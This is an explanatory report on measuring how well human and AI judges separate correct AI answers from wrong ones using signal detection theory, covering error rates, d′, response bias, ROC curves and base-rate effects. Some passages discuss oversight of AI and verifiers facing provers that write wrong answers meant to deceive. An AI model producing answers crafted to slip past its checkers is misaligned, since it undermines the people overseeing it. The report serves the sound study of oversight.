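# Signal detection analysis of how well judges tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones

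## The two errors a judge can make about an AI answer

Signal detection theory describes mathematically how an observer decides whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s to study radar detection and the hearing of faint tones in noise, and researchers in medicine and memory later adopted it. More recently, researchers have applied it to checking answers from AI systems. A *judge*, which may be a person or another AI model, looks at an answer and decides whether to accept it as correct. An ordinary accuracy score mixes how well the judge can tell correct answers from wrong ones with how readily the judge accepts answers in general. Signal detection theory separates the two.

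A judge can go wrong by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. The analysis depends on counting these two errors separately.

### What a verification study looks like

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used a typical design in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They took maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and collected answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each participant saw eight problems, four that the model had got right and four that it had got wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

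Each group of 25 people saw the answers in a different *format*. One group saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation arguing for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, so differences between groups on those four could not come from one group getting harder questions.

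The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem themselves. People who can solve the problem don't need the explanation, so testing them would show little about how the formats differ. The AI's answers were split evenly between correct and incorrect for a similar reason. If the AI were nearly always right, people who trusted every answer would nearly always be right too, and every format would appear to work well.

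Other studies use the same basic design but change the details. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used 14 AI models as judges of answers to questions about images. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed the explanation beside the answer. The judges picked one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", which the researchers then grouped into reject and accept. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school maths problem. The time limit made these judges weak, since most adults can do grade-school maths.

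Researchers seek out judges who are bad at the task because people will be in the same position if AI systems solve problems that their users cannot. These users cannot check an answer by working it out themselves, so they have to rely on whatever comes with it. Kirchner and colleagues call an output legible if a person or another trusted system can follow it well enough to spot any error, and they compare this with the written opinions that courts publish to justify their rulings. Much of this research rests on the hope that checking a solution is easier than producing one. This is true of a sudoku, but for AI answers it has to be tested, and the result may depend on the answer's format.

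Expertise does not make the problem go away, either. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, over a third of them still final-year students, to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Over four blocks of trials the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to zero. In the last block, then, every recommendation was wrong, and the physicians still ended up on the AI's side about 42% of the time. Only 12.5% of them said afterwards, without prompting, that they had noticed the decline. (The last block also paired sounds with visualizations of different recordings, which was meant as a further warning sign but may have confused people in its own right.)

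### Four outcomes and two rates

An answer is correct or wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The two rates are calculated from separate sets of answers, so a judge can do very well on one and terribly on the other. For example, a judge who accepts every answer has a false rejection rate of zero and a false acceptance rate of 100%.

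Which error is more common depends on the situation. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, in areas from skin cancer to fake news. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment, people rejected its answer 66% of the time if it was right (false rejection) and switched to it 20% of the time if it was wrong (false acceptance). These judges had their own opinion to defend, and a judge who has no idea of the answer has less reason to resist the AI's.

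*Pooled accuracy*, the share of all judgments that are right, is a weighted average of what happens in the two rows. If q is the share of wrong answers in the set, then

pooled accuracy = (1 − q) × (1 − false rejection rate) + q × (1 − false acceptance rate).

The main set in the study by Cai and colleagues had 84 correct answers and 96 wrong ones, so q is 0.533. Without explanations, the 14 AI judges on average rejected 23.3% of the correct answers and accepted 57.6% of the wrong ones. The formula gives a pooled accuracy of 0.467 × 76.7% + 0.533 × 42.4%, or about 58%. With a plain explanation attached, false rejections fell to 12.6% and false acceptances rose to 70.3%, for a pooled accuracy of about 57%. Accuracy hardly changed because the drop in false rejections nearly offset the rise in false acceptances.

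Computer scientists who study proof systems use *completeness* to mean that a judge accepts correct answers, and *soundness* to mean that it rejects incorrect ones. Kirchner and colleagues, who trained AI models to write and check solutions, start from strict versions of both. Completeness requires that a helpful "prover" always write a correct solution and that the "verifier" always accept it. Soundness requires that the verifier reject every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could produce, including a prover that is trying to fool it. No real judge meets these standards, so in practice the researchers look for a verifier that accepts most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and few of the deceptive ones.

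A low false rejection rate therefore corresponds loosely to completeness, and a low false acceptance rate to soundness. Completeness also depends on the prover, which must be able to produce correct solutions. The difference between soundness and a low false acceptance rate seems more important. Soundness concerns the most misleading wrong answers a system could write, while a measured false acceptance rate is an average over the wrong answers the researchers collected. A judge who does well against honest mistakes may do much worse against answers written to deceive.

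### What an accuracy figure hides

This example uses three invented formats, each tried on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. Format A might be the answer with a fluent explanation, B the answer alone, and C the answer with source passages, but the example depends only on the numbers.

| Format | Correct answers accepted | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
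| A | 84% | 16% | 50% | 67% |
| B | 69% | 31% | 31% | 69% |
| C | 84% | 16% | 31% | 76.5% |

Judges accepted 50 wrong answers under A and 31 under B, and rejected 16 correct answers under A and 31 under B. This difference should matter to both a hospital and a trivia app, and they might well choose differently. A and B differ almost entirely in *response bias* (how much evidence the judge demands before accepting) and hardly at all in *sensitivity* (how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones). Readers couldn't tell this from the last column alone, where A and B look nearly equal at 67% and 69%, with B perhaps slightly better.

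C matches A on correct answers and B on wrong ones, so anyone who dislikes both errors should prefer it to either. The accuracy column ranks C first but doesn't show where the gain comes from. C's 9.5-point lead over A comes entirely from catching more wrong answers, and its 7.5-point lead over B comes entirely from accepting more correct ones. These accuracy figures apply only to a set in which half the answers are wrong, because a different mix would change how much each type of answer counts.

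Real studies produce the same pattern as A and B. In the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, two formats tied at 60.4% accuracy. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75.0% of correct answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, while people who saw arguments for and against accepted 67.7% of correct answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. Accuracy can even rise while a judge catches fewer errors. For Gemma 3-27B, one of the AI judges that Cai and colleagues tested, adding explanations raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.7 percentage points but also raised the false acceptance rate by 8.3 to 10.4 points.

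Replacing accuracy with another single number does not obviously help. Cai and colleagues point out that if judges are scored by the share of their rejections that are deserved, a judge who rejects only two answers, both wrong, scores 100% while missing nearly every error. The flip rate is the share of wrong answers the judge rejected at first but accepts after seeing an explanation. It is 50% for a judge who caught 80 errors and then accepts 40 of them, and also for one who caught 4 and then accepts 2. Reporting both error rates avoids these problems.

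### Which answer is the "signal"?

Signal detection theory began with tones and blips that were either present or absent. Saying yes when the signal is present is a *hit*, and saying yes when it is absent is a *false alarm*. With AI answers, somebody has to choose what counts as the signal. This report treats a correct answer as the signal and accepting an answer as saying yes, so a hit is accepting a correct answer and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one. Cai and colleagues and Berger and colleagues use the same labels, as does *GeoContext* (2026), a test of whether AI models can confirm where a photo was taken. *GeoContext* also lists synonyms: the hit rate is the true-positive rate or recall, and the false alarm rate is the false-positive or false-acceptance rate.

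Treating an incorrect answer as the signal is just as natural for anyone who thinks of the judge as an inspector. Laws and ethical guidelines increasingly require people to oversee AI in high-risk settings, but they usually don't say what makes oversight effective. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose that it depends on reliably detecting errors, and that signal detection theory can show what helps or hinders this. Sensitivity is then how well people detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error given how much evidence of one they perceive. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones, so someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Under a different standard, the same complaint could be a false alarm instead of a hit.

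Some researchers have taken up the proposal. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, lists detecting erroneous outputs among the possible measures of effective oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the seminar, gives error detection a smaller role, as one of three ways oversight can work. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails. The most demanding is synergy, where the person and AI together outperform either alone. Synergy also requires the overseer not to interfere with good outputs. That requirement seems right, because an overseer who flags every output detects every error but doesn't help tell good outputs from bad ones.

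Moving from one convention to the other changes all four labels.

| What the judge does | Correct answer as signal | Error as signal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct answer | hit | correct rejection |
| Rejects a correct answer | miss | false alarm |
| Accepts a wrong answer | false alarm | miss |
| Rejects a wrong answer | correct rejection | hit |

Format A has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 50% in the middle column. In the right-hand column, the same judgments give a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 16%. Sensitivity (d′) is the same in both columns because it is the distance between correct and wrong answers on the judge's scale of evidence, and that distance is the same measured from either end. Response bias (criterion c) has a direction, so its sign reverses. A negative c means a leaning toward accepting answers when correct answers are the signal, and toward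 rejecting them when errors are the signal.

Words like "lenient" can also confuse readers, because their meaning depends on whether correct or incorrect answers count as the signal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, treats a corrected error as a hit and a needlessly changed true statement as a false alarm. It describes over-reliance on AI as a criterion that is too lenient, meaning lenient toward the AI. In standard usage, however, when errors are the signal, a person who rarely reports one has a *strict* criterion. The paper's advice applies whichever labels are used. A test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion, so it should also score how often people leave true statements alone.

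The names for the errors also vary. Berger and colleagues call them overreliance and underreliance. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), which is about language models in nuclear power, uses the terms misuse and disuse, but applies them to a model as a whole. Misuse is relying on an unreliable model, and disuse is neglecting a reliable one.

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate. For format A, false trust is 50 out of 134, or 37%, while the false acceptance rate is 50%. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, an explanation in favor of the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, but false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9% because acceptance of correct answers rose by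 more.

Finally, "sensitivity" has two meanings. In medicine, it is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, while specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. Schlicker and colleagues used the medical sense when they told their physicians that the heart-sound AI had 97% sensitivity and 89% specificity. If a judge is looking for correct answers, medical sensitivity is the share of correct answers the judge accepts. This is 84% for both A and C, even though judges under C are clearly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If the judge is looking for errors, it is the share of wrong answers rejected, which is 50% for A and 69% for C. Sensitivity in the signal detection sense, d′, is calculated from both rows of the outcome table.

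## Sensitivity and response bias

Sensitivity and response bias describe the process behind the decisions that the two error rates record, so measuring sensitivity and bias requires a model of how a judge gets from reading an answer to accepting or rejecting it. In the standard model, the judge forms an impression of how correct the answer seems and accepts the answer if that impression exceeds a cutoff, called the *criterion*.

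A radar operator has to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is a plane. An operator with a lower cutoff for saying "plane" will catch more planes without being any better at telling planes from noise. The magazine Acoustics Today (2021) traces signal detection theory to the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector there, and Spike Tanner applied it to human perception. David Green and John Swets then developed a general theory of detection, which they set out in their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Psychologists cite the book constantly, but Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, reported that fewer than half of the studies that could have used the theory did so.

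In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) credits one part of the theory to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that random noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel slightly heavier or lighter each time a person lifts it. An 18-gram weight will therefore sometimes feel heavier than a 20-gram one, and a person who then picks the wrong weight is accurately reporting what they felt rather than guessing. Likewise, a judge who accepts a wrong answer because it looked right is accurately reporting how it looked to them.

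### From an impression to a verdict

The first assumption is that the judge combines everything they notice about an answer into a single number. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone looking down a foggy street who combines the sound of footsteps, a trace of perfume and a faint outline into one strength of evidence that a person is there. Someone judging a physics answer might combine impressions of whether the steps follow, whether the result is a sensible size, and whether the formula looks like one from school.

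How correct an answer looks to the judge varies even among answers that are equally correct. Some correct answers look dubious because the truth is surprising, and some wrong ones look fine because the judge skimmed the line containing the mistake. The judge's attention also varies. Correct answers therefore produce a spread of impressions, and so do wrong answers. If the judge has any ability to tell them apart, correct answers look better on average, but the two spreads overlap.

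The model then assumes that both spreads are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. Nobody can observe a judge's scale of evidence, and shifting or stretching the whole scale changes none of the acceptance rates, so its zero point and units are arbitrary. It is convenient to measure in standard deviations and put zero halfway between the two curves. If d′ is the distance between their centers, wrong answers center on −d′/2 and correct answers on +d′/2.

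The judge places a criterion, c, on this scale and accepts every answer whose impression exceeds it. The acceptance rate for correct answers, H, is the area under the correct-answer curve above c, and the false acceptance rate, F, is the same area under the wrong-answer curve. Lowering c increases both H and F. As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, H can rise while F falls only if the curves overlap less.

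In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America told its members that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which was both disturbing and hard to explain. Part of the explanation was that they used different criteria. Radiologists later learned to check all the images using a low criterion for suspicion, then re-examine the suspicious ones using a high criterion. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias. A remedy aimed at the inspectors' ability to see faults would therefore usually be the wrong one.

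### Calculating d′ and c

The calculation works backwards from the two observed rates to the two hidden quantities. It uses the function z(p), which gives the point on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the center, with a proportion p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.31) is about −0.50. The function is NORM.S.INV in Excel and qnorm in R.

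The center of the correct-answer curve lies d′/2 − c above the criterion, and the center of the wrong-answer curve lies −d′/2 − c above it (usually a negative number, since most wrong answers fall short). The normal curve is symmetrical, so these distances are exactly what z gives for the two acceptance rates:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c, and adding the two lines removes d′:

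d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the three invented formats, the results are as follows. (β is another measure of response bias, explained below.)

| Format | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.994 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.496 | −0.496 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.994 | −0.496 | 1.49 | −0.25 | 0.69 |

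Under A, d′ is 0.994 − 0, or 0.99, and c is minus half of 0.994, or −0.50. The criterion is half a standard deviation below the midpoint between the curves, at the center of the wrong-answer curve, so the judge accepts half of the wrong answers. Under B, the criterion is at the midpoint, and the judge makes both kinds of error at the same rate. The distance between the curves is the same as under A, so only the criterion differs.

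C improves sensitivity by half a standard deviation. The judge's standards may be the same under B and C, since the false acceptance rate is 31% under both, even though C's c of −0.25 suggests a mild leaning toward acceptance compared with B. Suppose the source passages in C make correct answers look better without changing how wrong answers look. The correct-answer curve then moves up, and the midpoint between the curves moves up with it, which leaves an unchanged criterion below the midpoint. Landy measures the criterion from the center of the wrong-answer curve instead, which gives 0.50 for both B and C and 0 for A. Both conventions are legitimate, but readers need to know which one a paper uses. Some papers also omit the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning.

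A change in c also doesn't prove that a judge decided to be more trusting. If a polished layout makes every answer, correct or wrong, look half a standard deviation better, the acceptance rates change exactly as if the judge had lowered the criterion by half a standard deviation. Acceptance rates alone therefore can't show whether the judge lowered the criterion or kept it and found every answer more convincing, and the term "response bias" covers both cases.

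Researchers also cannot use the two rates alone to test whether the curves are normal and equally wide, because any pair of rates strictly between 0 and 1 gives a d′ and a c. They can check this with confidence ratings. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, argue for replacing d′ with d_a, which allows the curves to have different widths.

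### Response bias as a likelihood ratio

Older papers often report response bias as β (beta) instead of c. At any point on the judge's scale, the height of the correct-answer curve divided by the height of the wrong-answer curve shows how much more typical that impression is of correct answers than of wrong ones. This is the *likelihood ratio*, and β is its value at the criterion. With equally wide normal curves, the logarithm of the ratio at a point x is simply x × d′, so at the criterion

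ln β = c × d′.

For format A, ln β = −0.50 × 0.99 ≈ −0.49, so β is 0.61. A judge using this format accepts an answer even when the impression it gives is up to 1.6 times as typical of wrong answers as of correct ones. Under format B, β is 1, so the judge accepts an answer only if its impression is more typical of correct answers than of wrong ones.

β is useful for working out where the criterion ought to be, which depends on how often the AI is wrong and what each error costs. It is less useful for describing what judges do, because it changes with sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors prefer c for this reason. The problem is worst for a judge with no sensitivity. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. Then d′ is 0 and c is −1.28, which is a heavy leaning toward acceptance. But c × d′ is 0, so β is 1, the same value as for a perfectly neutral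 judge.

### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, whose name comes from early work on radar, shows every combination of F and H that a judge of fixed sensitivity could produce. F is on the horizontal axis and H is on the vertical axis. A judge who rejects everything is in the bottom left corner, and one who accepts everything is in the top right. As the criterion falls, the judge moves from the bottom left to the top right along a curve that bows toward the top left corner, where a perfect judge would be. The formula for the curve is H = Φ(d′ + z(F)), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion.

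These are some points on the curves for the two sensitivities in the example:

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted, d′ = 0.99 | Correct answers accepted, d′ = 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 44% |
| 16% | 50% | 69% |
| 31% | 69% (format B) | 84% (format C) |
| 50% | 84% (format A) | 93% |
| 69% | 93% | 98% |

A and B lie on the same curve, with A further up and to the right. C lies on a higher curve, directly above B and directly to the left of A. A company that uses format B could in principle get the results of format A by asking its judges to be less strict. Wixted describes how memory researchers do this. They might tell people to call a face "new" only if they are sure, or "old" only if they are sure, and in the model each instruction moves the person along the same curve. To get from B to C, the judges would have to become better at telling correct answers from incorrect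 ones, or the format would have to give them better information, because instructions like these would not be enough.

Whether A and B are equally sensitive depends on the shape of the curve. A researcher who doubts that judges use a hidden scale might instead subtract one acceptance rate from the other, which gives 34 points for A and 38 for B and puts B ahead. Wixted argues that every measure of accuracy implies a theory, even those chosen to avoid one. Subtracting the rates makes sense if judges of fixed ability move along a *straight* line as they become more lenient. This would happen if a judge either knew for certain whether an answer was right or had no information and guessed, with some bias toward accepting or rejecting.

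Wixted objects that people's confidence comes in degrees, which suits a continuous scale of evidence better. This seems right for most judgments of AI answers, where people can be 60% or 90% sure. But noticing that a solution has added 17 and 25 to get 43 is close to all-or-nothing, and a judge who mostly looks for errors like this may not fit the smooth curve very well.

### What different values of d′ mean

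Values in standard deviations are hard to picture, so the table converts them to acceptance rates for a neutral judge and for one who leans toward acceptance as much as the judges under format A. The last column gives the judge's accuracy when choosing between a correct answer and a wrong one.

| d′ | Correct / wrong answers accepted, c = 0 | Correct / wrong answers accepted, c = −0.50 | Accuracy when choosing between two answers |
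|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 31% / 69% | 50% / 84% | 24% |
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 69% / 69% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% / 31% | 84% / 50% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% / 16% | 93% / 31% | 92% |

A d′ of 0 means that the judge accepts the same share of correct and incorrect answers, whether it accepts many or few. A neutral judge gets about seven in ten verdicts right at a d′ of 1 and more than eight in ten at a d′ of 2.

Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, cite benchmarks for d′ in tasks where people judge one item at a time. Values below 0.74 are rather small, those from 0.74 to 1.81 are meaningful, and those above 1.81 are rather large. All three formats fall in the middle band, but these labels give little indication of whether a judge is good enough for a particular job. Wixted compares two people in a memory test who both have a d′ of 2. One has no response bias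 and gets 84% right. The other has a c of −1 and gets 74% right, correctly recognizing 98% of the faces seen before but mistaking half of the new ones for familiar faces. A judge of AI answers with the same d′ and c would accept half of the incorrect ones, despite having a "rather large" sensitivity.

d′ depends on the judge, the format and the set of answers, so it is not a fixed trait of the judge. The same person will have a high d′ on answers with blatant mistakes and a low one on answers with subtle mistakes. Calculating d′ also requires both correct and incorrect answers. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, every one of the AI's recommendations was wrong, so that block has a false acceptance rate but no H, and its d′ can't be calculated.

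A negative d′ means that the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. In psychology experiments this is usually an artifact. Stanislaw and Todorov list chance variation in small samples and people mixing up the "yes" and "no" responses as causes, and Düvel and Kopiez add people misunderstanding the categories or answering wrongly on purpose. Judges of AI answers could also have a negative d′ because they find the wrong answers more convincing. For example, in one puzzle a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think that the ball costs 10 cents, and a judge who shares this intuition will accept "10 cents" and reject the correct "5 cents". A test set full of such questions, or of answers written to deceive, could push d′ below zero.

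Verdicts from a judge with a d′ of −1 carry more information than those from a judge with a d′ of 0. Reversing every verdict turns −1 into +1 but leaves 0 unchanged, because those verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In practice, anyone reversing the verdicts has to know that the judge is being fooled and has to assume that the next batch will fool it just as reliably.

### Choosing between two answers

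Researchers can avoid many of the problems with criteria by showing the judge one correct answer and one wrong answer and asking which is correct. Psychologists call this a *two-alternative forced choice*. The judge picks whichever answer seems more likely to be correct, without needing a cutoff. Anything that makes both answers seem better by the same amount, such as a confident tone in each, doesn't change the choice.

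The judge chooses correctly whenever the correct answer's impression is the stronger. The difference between the two impressions is d′ on average. Because it contains the noise of both, its standard deviation is √2 instead of 1. The chance of a correct choice is therefore

Φ(d′/√2).

Accuracy in a forced choice comes to 76% for formats A and B and 85% for C. These percentages equal the areas under the two ROC curves, as a share of the whole square, and Landy shows that forced-choice accuracy and this area must match exactly. A forced choice therefore gives the same summary of sensitivity as the entire curve, without the need to trace it.

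Judges may still favor whichever answer comes first, and Landy reports that people in perception experiments often have such preferences. If the correct answer comes first half the time, a mild preference lowers accuracy only slightly. Under format A, a judge's accuracy falls from 76% to about 75% if the first answer gets a head start of half a standard deviation, and to 71% if the head start is a full standard deviation.

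Researchers also sometimes confuse the names, calling it a two-alternative forced choice when a judge accepts or rejects a single answer, because that too forces a choice between two alternatives. Düvel and Kopiez call this a mistake and cite an earlier paper that Kopiez co-wrote as an example. The confusion matters because putting forced-choice results into the ordinary formula for d′ makes the value about 41% too large (a factor of √2). Format A would then score 1.41 and look nearly as good as format C does in a study where judges accept or reject one answer at a time.

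Even when analyzed correctly, a forced choice doesn't show how often judges accept wrong answers, which many people want to know. A and B both come out at 76%, although judges accept far more wrong answers under A. The judge in a forced choice also knows that exactly one of the two answers is correct, which someone using an AI system usually doesn't. In a study of whether listeners can tell a real guitar amplifier from a digital imitation, Düvel and Kopiez played one recording at a time, because people who wonder about a guitar sound normally have only one recording to go on. A person with a single AI answer is in the same position. They may have to reject that answer without having another to replace it, which a forced choice never requires.

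## How the share of wrong answers changes pooled accuracy

The share of wrong answers determines how much each error rate counts toward pooled accuracy, so pooled accuracy can change even if judges behave the same way. Two formats may have different shares of wrong answers, which makes their scores hard to compare. Judges may also become more or less trusting as they learn how often the AI is wrong, which changes the error rates themselves.

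### The same judges at different shares

In terms of H, F and the share of wrong answers, q, the formula for pooled accuracy becomes

pooled accuracy = (1 − q) × H + q × (1 − F) = H − q × (H + F − 1).

If H and F stay the same, this is a straight line. It starts at H, when every answer is correct, and ends at 1 − F, when every answer is wrong. These are the values for the three invented formats:

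| Share of wrong answers | Format A | Format B | Format C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.6% | 69% | 82.5% |
| 44% | 69.0% | 69% | 77.4% |
| 50% | 67.0% | 69% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 56.8% | 69% | 72.0% |

Format A scores almost 12 points higher than format B when 10% of answers are wrong and 12 points lower when 80% are, although judges are equally sensitive under both. A team choosing between the formats would therefore pick A if it tested them on easy questions and B if it used hard ones.

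The line slopes downward if H + F is more than 1, which happens exactly when c is negative. Accuracy therefore falls as wrong answers become more common if judges lean toward accepting answers, and rises if they lean toward rejecting them. B's line is flat because its judges lean neither way.

Two lines can cross only if one format has higher acceptance rates for both correct and wrong answers. They cross where

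q / (1 − q) = (difference in H) / (difference in F).

For A and B this is 15/19, so q is about 44%. C's line never falls below A's or B's, because C is at least as good as they are on both correct and incorrect answers.

The result of a real comparison by Berger and colleagues could reverse in the same way. In the usual method, a person sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision. In the alternative they tested, a person and the AI decide separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. The alternative was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the alternative was more accurate overall, by about 4.5 points in the researchers' estimate. If those two differences stayed the same, the methods would be equally accurate with an AI that was wrong about 47% of the time, and the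 usual method would be more accurate with an AI that was wrong more often.

### The veracity effect in lie detection

Lie detection researchers encountered this problem decades ago. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of more than 200 studies in which untrained people judged whether statements were true. They judged 54% of all statements correctly, but 61% of truths and 47% of lies. They called about 57% of the statements true.

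This higher accuracy on truths is the *veracity effect*, which results from people's general tendency to believe what they hear. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, credits the idea to Hee Sun Park, who published a probability model of it with him in 2001. The model uses the formula above, with true statements in place of correct answers, so overall accuracy equals accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, it gives 59.6% accuracy if one statement in ten is a lie and 48.4% if nine in ten are. The well-known 54% applies only to an even split, and Levine warns that conclusions about accuracy don't carry over from one mix of truths and lies to another.

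Levine, Clare and colleagues, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the share of lies in three experiments with a total of 568 people. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages (the average correlation was 0.61), both for people who took part in the conversation and for people who only watched. Burgoon, in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, objected that the Park-Levine model describes this pattern without explaining it. She is right that the formula is only arithmetic, and it would hold equally well for a judge who tossed a weighted coin. But it still shows that an accuracy score means little unless the share of honest messages is also known.

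The mix of truths and lies also determines whether making people suspicious is a good idea. Suspicion lowers accuracy on truths and raises it on lies. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) reports that these effects average out overall, but that result is for typical experiments. If most messages were honest, the same suspicion would lower overall accuracy.

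A judge who leans toward disbelief is least accurate when judging honest people. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, judge whether people were lying. In interviews about cheating, it judged that more than three-quarters of the interviewees had cheated and were lying about it. People judge these interviews with over 70% accuracy, but the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the researchers used a realistic mix of honest and dishonest interviewees.

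### When one format gets better answers

Suppose researchers compare unexplained answers from an old model with explained answers from a new one. Fewer of the explained answers will be wrong, so judges who lean toward acceptance will score higher with explanations even if the explanations don't help them. Under format A, accuracy rises from 67% to 77% when the share of wrong answers falls from 50% to 20%, even though the judges' error rates stay the same.

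The same problem can arise with a single model. Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning first, so a set of answers with reasoning may contain fewer errors than a set without. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the answers fixed and changing only what appears beside them, as Cai and colleagues did with their image questions.

The share of wrong answers can also change between testing and use. Some systems let the AI handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 122 low-confidence test items went to people this way, and the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. With 62% of the answers wrong, format A would score 63% and format B 69%. A company that tested both formats on all of its AI's answers might well choose A and then use it only on the cases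 where B does better. Low-confidence answers may also be harder to judge, in which case the formula alone won't predict how accurately people judge them.

The researchers also showed people the model's two leading candidate answers. This raised human accuracy well above the baseline on items the AI had answered correctly, but not meaningfully on items it had answered incorrectly. The average benefit would therefore look larger on a set where the AI was usually right.

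### Judges react to the share of errors

The calculations so far assume that H and F stay the same. But people change how they judge when the thing they are looking for becomes rare.

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked non-experts to find tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. People did 2,000 searches in which only 2% of the images contained a tool and a few hundred in which half did. They missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rare and raised fewer false alarms. A later experiment with very common targets produced the opposite pattern.

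Experts show this *prevalence effect* too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammogram cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers during normal screening, more than double the rate in the session.

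*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion, c, shifted toward "no target" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift is measured in standard deviations across people, not in units of c. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to find larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results.

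A wrong answer is the target for someone checking an AI's work. If the prevalence effect carries over to this task, people who check a very reliable AI will be more inclined to accept its answers and will miss a larger share of its few errors.

However, feedback makes this hard to predict. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after each search whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback and began putting more borderline items into a category when it became rare. Judging a short answer seems closer to sorting than to searching, and AI users often never learn whether they judged correctly. As the AI improves and wrong answers become rarer, they might therefore call more borderline answers wrong.

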